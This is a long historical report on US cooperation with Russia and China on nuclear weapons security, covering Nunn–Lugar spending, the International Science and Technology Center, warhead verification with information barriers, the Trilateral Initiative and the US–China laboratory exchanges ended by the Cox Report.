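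These projects cost about $5.1 billion. Most of the chemical weapons money went to one plant at Shchuch'ye, a storage site that held nearly 2 million shells and rocket warheads filled with nerve agent. Construction began in March 2003, and the plant began destroying the weapons in March 2009, after the target date of 2008. The storage money paid for a fortified building at Mayak, in the Urals, designed to hold the material from 25,000 warheads.

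### Why laboratory contracts moved faster

Nunn–Lugar also had money for securing plutonium and enriched uranium, and the official negotiations over it produced little before 1995. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) compares the spending on that official route with the spending on laboratory contracts:

| Route | Committed, fiscal years 1991–95 | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Official, Russia | $27.5 million | $2.0 million |
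| Official, Ukraine | $21.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Official, Kazakhstan | $7.6 million | $1.1 million |
| Official, Belarus | $2.6 million | None |
| Laboratory contracts, Russia (1994–95 only) | $17.1 million | $14.3 million |

GAO warned that the Defense Department's spending figures lagged behind the work done, which might be worth almost twice as much as the figures showed. Even at double the reported spending, the official program would have used about 13 percent of its money, compared with 84 percent for the laboratories.

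Russian secrecy was part of the reason. In March 1994 American officials proposed starting at two plants that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. Minatom refused, saying the two sides first needed experience with material that was useless for bombs. That summer it turned down a plan for quick repairs, and it opened its first five sensitive sites only in January 1995. It was also fighting with Russia's nuclear regulator over which of them was in charge of nuclear security.

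But secrecy cannot explain the low spending in the other three countries. According to GAO, their governments were more willing to let Americans work at sensitive sites, yet the program had spent only $1.8 million of the $31.7 million committed there. Defense Department officials blamed the requirements to use American goods and arrange audits, neither of which applied to the laboratory contracts.

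The Nunn–Lugar budget supplied $15 million for the laboratory contracts in 1995, so the source of the money had little effect on speed. Money from the same appropriation moved faster when scientists could choose the supplier and deal with the people who ran the building. Defense Department officials objected to comparing the two routes, which they called complementary. Their objection was reasonable, because the laboratories could not have done most of what Nunn–Lugar did.

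### Work that needed governments

Missiles and submarines belonged to the Russian armed forces, and no laboratory director could negotiate their destruction. Laboratory directors also could not protect contractors from lawsuits or promise Ukraine aid in return for its warheads. Laboratory cooperation also started on a smaller scale. Los Alamos's first two contracts with VNIIEF totaled about $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of Shchuch'ye.

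Presidents could also break a deadlock. For years Russia would not say how many warhead storage sites needed better security, or let Americans in to design the improvements. Agreements in February 2003 gave American staff limited access. In February 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin promised to speed up the work, and Russia then identified the remaining sites. The Defense and Energy Departments finished installing the new security systems by the end of 2008. At the bases of Russia's missile forces, the Energy Department finished almost two years early.

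Approval from national leaders did not solve every technical problem. Ukraine still had solid-fuel rocket motors from its SS-24 missiles, and it could not agree with the United States on how to dispose of them. The Pentagon stopped requesting new funds for the project in 2006. Ukraine then paid for a plant to wash out the fuel with water, and the United States bought the empty casings. A disposal plant opened only in May 2013, almost twenty years after Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons.

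### The International Science and Technology Center

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create a center in Moscow that would pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Machine-Gunning Mosquitoes* (2016) quotes Glenn Schweitzer, the center's first director, recalling deserted laboratories and scientists driving taxis. Little-known foreign companies were hiring Russian scientists, which added to Western fears about emigration.

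The center began funding projects in 1994, and a similar one in Ukraine followed in 1995. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains how a project got American money:

1. A team of scientists wrote a proposal. Their own government had to approve it and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons.
2. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments looked for conflicts with American policy and for possible military uses. They rejected a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.
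3. American scientists judged the quality of the research. Reviewers recommended against any project in which fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons specialists.
4. The center paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Their institute could receive no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads.

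This design prevented ministries and institute directors from controlling the salaries, and some AI proposals now copy it. The center also gave the Pentagon a legal channel for joint projects on defense against biological weapons, since the Pentagon could not reach agreements with the Russian ministries that controlled biological research. But host governments still decided who could apply. Four biological institutes under Russia's Defense Ministry never submitted a proposal, and the State Department had no way to reach their scientists.

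GAO auditors looked at 35 projects and found that the centers were following their own monitoring rules. The auditors were less sure what the payments achieved. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union. Three-quarters of the funded scientists spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and some spent only a few days. The contracts did not allow auditors to ask what the scientists did the rest of the time.

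The Moscow center eventually awarded $836.5 million to projects involving more than 70,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about $12,000 per person over the center's whole time in Russia, before subtracting equipment and overheads. The money probably helped many families through the 1990s, but it was too little to move a weapons scientist permanently into civilian work.

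The Energy Department's program to find commercial uses for Soviet research had a worse record. In 1999 GAO found that American weapons laboratories had spent nearly half of the program's money, and that Russian institutes had received only about a third after Russian taxes, fees and other charges. Congress then limited the American laboratories' share to 35 percent and told the government to negotiate a tax exemption. The department later claimed that the program had created more than 2,700 long-term private jobs, but Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that it had relied on its partners' word for the number.

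### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

Critics of Nunn–Lugar argued that if Washington paid for something Moscow would otherwise have bought, Moscow could spend the savings on new weapons. The 1991 law's conditions on modernization and on the recipient's own spending addressed the same worry. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, gave the critics some support in June 1992, when he testified that the first agreements would bring in $100 million and relieve an "already stressed" national budget.

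One reply is that the aid came mostly as equipment, and equipment such as armored blankets for warheads cannot be turned into new missiles. This is only a partial answer, because a ministry that gets the blankets for free does not have to buy them and can spend the money on weapons.

A better reply is that Russia would not have paid for much of the work. In the fall of 1992 its parliament was cutting every ministry's budget. If a missile would otherwise have stayed in its silo for lack of money, American help with destroying it freed no money for anything else. Alexei Arbatov, a leading member of the parliament's defense committee, told Harahan that help with treaty cuts was a less important reason for accepting the aid than protecting warheads in transit and getting them back from the other republics. The objection is therefore more plausible for the railcars, which the Russian military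 badly wanted, than for the missiles. But protecting warheads from theft during rail transport also benefited the United States.

The sums were also small. The Defense Department program provided almost $1.8 billion over 22 years for eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia, or about $80 million a year. Even if the aid had freed the same amount in Russia's own budget, that money could not have paid for a major rearmament. In return, the United States got rid of weapons designed to attack it, which is why William Perry, a former defense secretary, called the program "defense by other means".

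The objection is much harder to dismiss for scientists' salaries. A physicist who spent four months a year on a civilian grant could spend the other eight designing weapons, and the grant made it easier for the institute to keep him. One critic quoted by Government Executive said the Energy Department's program had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. Nobody knows how common this was, since the auditors could not follow the scientists back to their regular jobs. The objection became stronger once Russia could pay for its own security and scientists, because American aid was then more likely to replace money that Moscow would have spent anyway.

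### How the program ended

Russia left the science center first. President Dmitry Medvedev announced the withdrawal in August 2010, and the center later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

In mid-2012 the United States proposed to extend the umbrella agreement with most of its original terms. Russia had accepted those terms when it could not afford to secure its weapons, but by 2012 it could. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials called the agreement unfair because it gave Americans extensive access to Russian nuclear sites without giving Russians similar access to American ones. Access had been reciprocal in 1988, when each side measured the other's nuclear test and searched the other's luggage.

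Some American analysts thought the Russian complaint was reasonable. The Pentagon had little room to compromise, because its contracting rules required access to whatever it paid for. In March 2013 it told Congress that it would have to start closing projects if a new agreement lacked adequate legal protections.

The umbrella agreement expired in June 2013. A few days earlier, the two governments had signed a narrower replacement based on a 2003 accord that European donors used for nuclear cleanup in Russia. The replacement had its own rules on liability and taxes, so those issues were no longer obstacles. But Russia's Defense Ministry would not take part, and joint work on missiles and warheads stopped. Work on chemical weapons also ended. Covering all of these projects with one legal document had made them easier to start, but it also meant they all lost their legal basis when that document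 expired.

The Energy Department expected to keep working with Rosatom, the state corporation that had succeeded Minatom, but Russia ended most of that work in late 2014. Congress's defense bill for fiscal year 2016 also barred the department from spending nonproliferation money on contracts or aid in Russia unless the secretary granted a waiver. In 2016 Russia suspended a separate agreement on eliminating surplus plutonium, though Roth thought the suspension made little practical difference because the two sides already needed to renegotiate the agreement.

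Some planned security improvements at Russian nuclear sites were unfinished when cooperation stopped. A later GAO review, summarized by Homeland Security Today, found little specific information about how secure those sites were.

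## Measuring warheads without revealing their design

Under Nunn–Lugar, Americans could watch a crew cut up a missile, but they could not watch Russian technicians take apart a warhead, because the shape and composition of its parts are secret. An American visitor could not check a Russian official's claim that a sealed container held plutonium from a dismantled warhead. A good radiation detector could verify the claim, but its readings would also reveal details of the design, a problem already apparent when NRDC and the Academy measured a Soviet warhead on the Black Sea in 1989. In the 1990s the weapons laboratories began trying to build an instrument that would test such a claim and reveal nothing else.

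### Thresholds and templates

The laboratories worked on two methods. In attribute measurement, the instrument checks whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In template matching, it compares the object's radiation with that recorded earlier from an object both sides accept as genuine.

Mass makes a simple example. *Testing the AVNG* (2010) describes an instrument, built at VNIIEF, that checked whether a container held more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. For a container with 4 kilograms inside, the measurement would go roughly like this:

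1. An operator puts the closed container into a shielded chamber.
2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the pattern shows the proportions. Suppose that 6 percent is plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239.
3. Another detector counts neutrons. Atoms of plutonium-240 split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the number of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 there is, in this case 240 grams.
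4. A computer divides 240 grams by 0.06 and gets 4,000 grams.
5. The result is above 2 kilograms, so a green light comes on. Below the threshold, the light would be red.

The inspector sees only the green light, which would look the same for 2.1 or 6 kilograms of plutonium. The gamma rays also show whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. The usual test is a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. Here the ratio is 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064.

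Hiding the exact figure also makes cheating easier. In a chapter of *Transparency in Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the physicist Richard Garwin (2003) imagines a country whose warheads contain either 4 or 6 kilograms of plutonium. The threshold has to be well below 4 kilograms, or some of the lighter warheads would fail. The owner could therefore take 2 kilograms out of each heavy warhead and still get a green light. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, a thousand green lights show only that a store holds more than two tons of plutonium, even if the owner has declared six tons.

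Templates are much harder to fool in this way. Garwin reports a trial of a Sandia template system on fifteen objects: eight pits (the plutonium cores of warheads), five complete bombs or missile warheads, and two secondaries (the fusion stages of thermonuclear weapons). The system matched every object to its own template and confused only two pits, which were almost identical.

A template is itself a detailed record of a secret design, so someone has to keep it safe between inspections. Inspectors also need to know that the template was made from a real warhead and that nobody has since altered it to match a fake. Attribute measurements are instead compared with a published number, which nobody needs to hide or guard.

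### The information barrier

The hardware and procedures that stand between the detectors and the light are called an information barrier. In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), American, Russian and international specialists set out the design they had agreed on for plutonium:

- Shielded cabinets stop electronic signals from getting in or out.
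- The computers have no hard drives. Their programs sit on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements stay in memory that goes blank when the power is cut.
- The operator can press a few simple switches and has no keyboard.
- If anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate device called a "security watchdog" cuts the power.
- In an "open" mode, for unclassified samples only, inspectors can see all the data.

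The host, who owns the secret object, has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, which specialists call certification. The inspector needs authentication, or assurance that the instrument measures what is in the container, because it could be rigged to show a green light after a few minutes whatever was inside.

Certification and authentication conflict because the host wants as little information as possible to leave the instrument, while the inspector needs information to trust it. This conflict also makes the instruments harder to repair. Two early American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes in private, but this required another one-way device to reassure the inspector that the host was not using the connection to tamper with the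 result.

It is also unclear who should supply the instrument. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) explains that if the inspectors bring it, the host will want to examine it by secret methods, might reject it without giving a reason, and might never return it. Inspectors who do get it back have to wonder what the host did to it. If the host builds it, the inspectors have to trust a sealed box made by the country they are checking.

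### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

American and Russian weapon designers needed permission to talk about warheads before they could discuss an instrument for measuring them without revealing their design. In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a side meeting on dismantling warheads. Paul White of Los Alamos reported the request to Washington, which was slow to answer. Meanwhile, Roger Hagengruber, a vice president at Sandia, paid for joint seminars on safety from internal funds, with the State Department's approval. Participants in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) recalled that the laboratories had 40 small projects under way by the end of September 1993, worth $500,000 in all.

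The governments then needed only three short rounds of talks in 1994 to agree on a formal exchange. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) and its Russian counterpart named the three American weapons laboratories and three Russian institutes as participants. They could exchange only unclassified information, but either side could mark what it gave as "sensitive", and the other had to keep it from third parties. This created a category between secret and public. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF thought working out procedures for such exchanges was one of the program's achievements.

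Some of the results were practical. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, Livermore specialists explained how they used a solvent to remove explosive that had stuck to warhead parts. The Russians announced that the United States had "given us a gift". Sandia and VNIIA, its counterpart in Moscow, had each developed a system for monitoring warheads in their containers, so they swapped systems and tested each other's.

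When the governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added a statement on warhead dismantlement that White called deliberately ambiguous. The laboratories used it to run dozens of workshops and projects on how inspectors might follow a warhead through dismantlement. VNIITF alone did nearly 50 projects and developed a model process for training inspectors. White said that neither government ever put these methods to practical use.

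The agreement expired in 2005. Many American participants blame tighter Russian security, while some Russian participants blame new American demands about liability. Several Sandia staff told Hecker that the program had lost its focus after 2000, when new funding added arms control projects and laboratories that did not design weapons. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies also counts more than 36 counterterrorism projects after the September 2001 attacks. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF recalled that the authorities had rejected proposals on transparency and on computer models of dismantlement, and in 2003 had told the institutes not to sign new contracts.

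These explanations fit together. The 1994 agreement ruled out lawsuits over damage caused by using the exchanged information, but left the terms of joint experiments to separate documents. This arrangement suited seminars, but once much of the work consisted of paid contracts and experiments on sensitive subjects, both the lawyers and the security services had more reason to object.

### The Trilateral Initiative

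In September 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), launched a parallel effort called the Trilateral Initiative, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, would also monitor plutonium and enriched uranium that the United States and Russia no longer needed for weapons. The United States had already offered the agency twelve tons of such material in 1993 but could take it back at any time, whereas the commitment under the new agreements would be permanent.

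The simplest course was to wait until the material had been melted down or otherwise converted and no longer had a secret shape or composition. But conversion was slow and expensive. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that decades could pass before inspectors saw the material. He wanted inspections to begin while the plutonium was still in the form of warhead parts. Both countries also had a legal reason to hide the measurements, because the Nonproliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA is an international body.

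The working group first looked for a detector that was physically incapable of revealing a secret, but found none. It then settled on three attributes to check: whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether its mass was above a threshold to be agreed for each site.

The participants also decided what the system would verify. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008) lists four options, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they come off their missiles. The group chose to accept classified objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. A green light would therefore mean that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, wherever it came from. This made the instrument easier to build and avoided the use of templates, but the system could not prove that Russia or the United States had dismantled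 a particular warhead.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA and had largely settled arrangements for a first site in each country, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. In September 2002 they declared the work complete. The final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent inspections, but the group had worked out a method only for plutonium and had not solved the authentication problem.

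### The demonstration at Los Alamos

On 16 August 2000 a Russian delegation at Los Alamos watched an American instrument measure a real pit. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the scientists showed it was weapons-grade plutonium, as declared, without releasing classified information. The demonstration was separate from the Trilateral Initiative, though many of the same specialists took part. They had doubled the number of attributes to six:

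| Attribute | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Gamma rays characteristic of plutonium stand out clearly from the background |
| Isotopes | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | Above 500 grams |
| Age | Plutonium older than 1 January 1997 |
| Metal rather than oxide | No combined gamma-ray and neutron signs of plutonium oxide |
| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors more than 15 percent from the average of all eight |

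The mass threshold was so low because the United States had declassified only the fact that every American pit containing plutonium holds at least 500 grams of it. A higher threshold would have been more useful to an inspector, but it might have revealed classified information.

The Americans first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, so that the Russians could see the data. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Afterward, the Russians chose one of the earlier samples for a repeat measurement in secure mode, to check whether the lights still showed the same results. Finally, the Americans showed that the instrument shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

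The demonstration was good evidence that an information barrier could let foreigners attend the measurement of a real weapon part. It was weaker evidence that the lights reflected the actual measurement, because the Americans had supplied the instrument, the pit and the building. An instrument with a hidden rule to pass anything inside a pit container would have behaved the same way.

### A Russian instrument in Sarov

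American and Russian specialists kept working on authentication after the Trilateral Initiative ended. They wrote the specifications for the VNIIEF instrument together, VNIIEF built it, and the Americans reviewed the parts, plans and tests over several years. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the design guarded against a rigged light. One computer made the measurements, and another controlled whether the system was in open or secure mode. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer. The measuring computer therefore received no signal that a secret object was inside, and if it was built as designed, it would treat secret and unclassified samples alike.

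VNIIEF demonstrated the instrument in June 2009, using plutonium samples made at Mayak with certified masses and proportions of isotopes. The Americans had checked the data behind those figures. Because the instrument was in a secure area, they sat in a conference room elsewhere with a telephone and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's work.

They used simple tricks to check that the video was genuine. They telephoned the operators and asked them to "smile and wave at the camera", then looked for the wave on the recording. Each morning they handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video. They also chose which sample came next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container. The results were as expected.

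The Sarov demonstration went further on authentication than the one at Los Alamos, but it involved no weapon parts, and the observers never entered the room. They had good reason to believe that the instrument worked on those three days. Inspectors would need the same confidence for years, at sites where the host had custody of the equipment between visits.

### Why no inspections followed

The two governments lost interest before the instruments were ready. The Bush administration withdrew its support for a package of disarmament steps that included the Trilateral Initiative, and Putin's government was less keen than Yeltsin's. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new administrations chose to "call it a success, and walk away". A 2000 agreement on disposing of 34 tons of plutonium in each country had already drawn attention away from the initiative. Different American officials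 negotiated that agreement, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over.

Mayhew lists three other unsettled issues: authentication, cost, and the conditions under which plutonium would count as permanently removed from weapons use. Cost is unlikely to have been decisive, since one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year, about a twentieth of what the United States spent on securing Russian nuclear material. Authentication was a more serious obstacle. In 2001 Shea called it the IAEA's "most challenging" task, and the Russian instrument was not ready for a demonstration until almost eight years later.

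The two countries had agreed on no rule that a warhead measurement could check, however good the instrument. Their arms treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and as SIPRI noted, the monitoring arrangements left out warhead facilities. CORRTEX, by contrast, could be used to check a treaty limit of 150 kilotons, and the White House wanted it used. No treaty required either country to show anyone a pit, so a government that agreed to inspections would have risked its secrets for little in return.

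Joint development let the Americans judge the instrument in a way that separate work could not have. When they came to Sarov, they recognized every component and knew how the instrument was supposed to behave, so they could tell whether it did. They would have had much less basis for judging a finished Russian box. Joint work was less important for the information barrier itself. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010), Luke, a Livermore scientist, observes that the Russian barrier resembled earlier American ones and thinks this was mainly because both countries were hiding the same facts.

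Luke also thought the project succeeded partly because its scope was narrow. It covered only three attributes and only plutonium, and the participants agreed from the start that the data were secret. The specialists met twice a year at first and spoke every month. But he wrote that the work still took much too long, partly because of budgets and policy decisions outside the scientists' control, and that many of the people involved left during the project.

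Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, describe the resulting framework as ready for any nuclear-armed state to finish and use. Mayhew sees a case for doing such technical work before governments want an agreement, and Baker (2023) sees the same case for AI hardware in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. But an instrument developed early does not stay trusted while it goes unused. The IAEA took no part in the later work on the Russian prototype and would have to authenticate it for itself before using it.

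## The American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–1999

In 1994, the year Los Alamos signed its first contracts to secure Russian plutonium, Siegfried Hecker tried to start a similar program with China. Weapons scientists in both countries wanted it, and both governments allowed some of it. The two sides held their first workshops in 1996 and a joint demonstration in 1998, but the program stopped in early 1999 and has never resumed. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Americans who helped run it. Hecker published his history in July 2026, and two laboratory specialists wrote accounts in 1998 and 1999.

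### Yang Fujia

The early contacts depended on Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai rather than at a weapons laboratory. In 1964 he had worked in Copenhagen in the same research group as Ray Nix, who later joined Los Alamos, and the two stayed in touch. Yang came to Los Alamos with the Chinese delegation of 1978, and he arranged Harold Agnew's visit to the Lop Nur test site. It seemed remarkable that a professor could do this, but Hecker found an explanation in Yang's 2022 obituary, which said that Yang had worked at Lop Nur himself and had been involved in a Chinese nuclear test in 1984.

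In June 1988 Yang brought five scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics to Los Alamos, among them Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later, five Americans toured Lop Nur and several of the academy's other sites. Hecker says their hosts knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had ties to American intelligence. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

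### "No mixing"

In February 1994 Yang returned to the American weapons laboratories with five other visitors. They included Hu Side, who soon became director of the academy, and General Qian Shaojun of COSTIND, the military commission that oversaw the academy. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site because Americans had seen Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

Hecker went to China in March. He had spent two years watching Russian institutes run out of money and wanted to know whether China's plutonium and enriched uranium were in similar danger. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian center outside Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". But he found no turmoil in the nuclear complex. China's problem was long isolation and a lack of expertise, so Washington had less reason to hurry than in Russia.

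Yang arranged an invitation for Hecker to visit the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, Sichuan province. On 22 May, Yang advised him by fax that he could deal directly with Hu Side if he came as a scientist but would have to go through COSTIND if he came as an official, with "no mixing".

Hecker learned the reason for this advice in October. The academy's director could approve foreign visits and joint work with foreign institutes or companies on his own authority, as long as they complied with Chinese law. He needed his superiors' permission only if foreign officials took part, so adding one American official to a delegation could move the decision from the laboratory to the military.

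Hecker thought this gave the academy "surprising independence". But Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programs, writes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that COSTIND funded the academy and had final approval over its activities until spring 1998. The accounts are compatible if COSTIND approved the program as a whole and left individual visits to the director.

The October visit went well. The Chinese scientists were candid, even about the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, and gave Hecker a list of eight subjects for joint work. One was nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, the measures that show nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Most of the others were scientific topics such as lasers, shock waves, accelerators and computational physics. Du Xiangwan, a deputy head of the academy, had told Hecker in March that they were writing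 a paper together and had just finished the introduction.

During the week Hecker's group was in Mianyang, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, and nobody told the Americans. According to a recent history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated the main principles of a more advanced generation of warheads.

### What Washington approved

The United States authorized the program in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department wrote to the Energy Department asking it to set up scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle dates the program from this letter. Hecker says "it wasn't quite that simple", because the letter followed more than a decade of contacts and a proposal he had taken to Charles Curtis, the under secretary who had also approved the work on Russian plutonium.

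The letter suggested starting with arms control and nonproliferation and considering other subjects case by case. A group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and two White House offices then had to approve each topic. In 1995 it accepted four:

- protecting and accounting for nuclear material
- technology for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
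- technical questions about monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation

The group later added export controls, the rules on selling nuclear technology abroad. It never added the basic physics that made up most of the Chinese list and came first in Hecker's recommendations. Washington had followed the opposite order in Russia, starting with physics.

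Hecker blames a "stifling" bureaucracy. He appealed to senior officials at the Pentagon and the State Department, but only Curtis supported him. Most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker's complaint leaves out another reason for caution, which was technical. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so Chinese weapon designers could probably have learned more from research on shock waves or computer modeling than Russian ones did.

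The narrow agenda changed who took part. The Energy Department brought in other laboratories that specialized in safeguards, and the Chinese brought in the civilian Institute of Atomic Energy. Los Alamos lost its close ties with the academy's weapons researchers, who had little to do with accounting for plutonium. Hu Side later told Hecker that about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked in that area.

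The program was also tiny. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories, according to Marco Di Capua, the Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs, in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford University critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues. Each country covered its own costs, unlike in the much larger Russian program. This kept the program from being suspected of subsidizing Chinese weapons, but it also meant that few people on either side had much to lose if the work stopped.

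### Guarding against espionage

The managers expected the Chinese to look for secrets. Di Capua describes several layers of protection at Livermore:

1. The group in Washington approved each subject in advance.
2. Counterintelligence officers checked the background of every Chinese visitor.
3. Visitors could enter only selected unclassified areas, under escort. The exception was the director's office, where they went for reasons of protocol.
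4. Officers briefed American travelers before each trip to China and questioned them afterward.
5. American delegations stayed together, brought their own interpreters and booked their own hotels. They spoke English even if they knew Chinese.
6. The American embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit.

The managers also worried about politics. Their list of risks included "mishaps, real or perceived", which could end the program or the careers of the people in it.

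### The workshops and the Beijing demonstration

The laboratories held a series of workshops in 1996 and 1997 to choose joint projects. One of the more successful workshops, on export controls, took place in Beijing in August 1997, the same week the Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear technology. Eighteen of the academy's scientists made a 28-hour journey from Mianyang to attend. The Americans explained how their weapons scientists helped officials decide which goods to control. Prindle reports that a representative of the academy wanted the academy to play a similar role in China, saying that its experts knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us".

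Other proposals failed because of Chinese secrecy. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both sides record seismic waves from mining explosions, to learn how to tell such explosions from nuclear tests. The academy said this was outside its responsibilities. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared that the recordings might help outsiders work out the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, since seismologists had used the NRDC's chemical explosions in Kazakhstan for much the same purpose.

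The main project, a demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, took place at the Institute of Atomic Energy's safeguards laboratory, about 45 kilometers from Beijing. Hecker dates it to June 1998, but Di Capua gives 21 July, shortly after President Clinton's visit to Beijing. Prindle, writing before the event, also expected it in July.

The two sides equipped a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments to measure it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. Chinese officials and plant managers could then see how the parts worked together, much as Russian managers had seen the model from Arzamas-16 in 1995. Scientists from the academy and the three American laboratories also wrote a guide to the subject in English and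 Chinese.

In late 1998 the joint steering committee chose its next projects. One was to take a technique from the demonstration and apply it at a Chinese nuclear fuel factory, which would have been the program's first improvement at a working plant. Another was joint work on seismic monitoring with the Northwest Institute, which had refused two years earlier. Neither project took place.

### The Cox Report

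In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October it began to investigate the nuclear laboratories as well, because in 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a document containing classified details of the W88, a warhead carried on American submarines. He also had information on other American warheads.

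The Cox Committee finished the classified version of *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* on 3 January 1999, and the government released a declassified version on 25 May. The report charged that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. It also presented the laboratory exchanges as a route by which secrets had reached China.

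On 6 March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors accused him of moving large amounts of restricted weapons data to an easily accessible computer, but never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one felony count, and the judge released him with an apology. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage "fell short of our standards". Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

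The joint program was already stopping by the time Lee lost his job, mostly because the Chinese side was pulling back. In February, after the committee's conclusions became known, the Northwest Institute said the seismic work would have to wait for a better moment. The Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, canceled his trip to a meeting at Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions. Hecker writes that Beijing then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, while American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged it.

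### What the investigators found

The Stanford critique appeared in December 1999. Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist, pointed out in his chapter that the committee had spent only about two months on nuclear weapons and gave them 35 of some 900 pages. Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the government on arms control, found that the committee offered no evidence beyond the Taiwan document for its broadest charge of theft. He thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. Di Capua added that none of the laboratory exchanges had come close to information that could help China's weapons program.

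These critics had their own loyalties. Di Capua was defending a program he worked on, and Panofsky had been close to Chinese physicists since the 1970s. But Representative John Spratt, a member of the Cox committee, also had doubts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), he called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had given China design information on a par with America's.

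American intelligence agencies made their own assessment, which they completed in April 1999. Its main conclusions appear in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*:

- China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88 and several other modern American warheads.
- This had probably sped up its work on future weapons by steering designers away from less promising approaches.
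- China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.
- No new Chinese weapon in service had yet resulted from it.
- Analysts could not say how much China had learned from spying and how much from scientific contacts, publications, press leaks or its own research.

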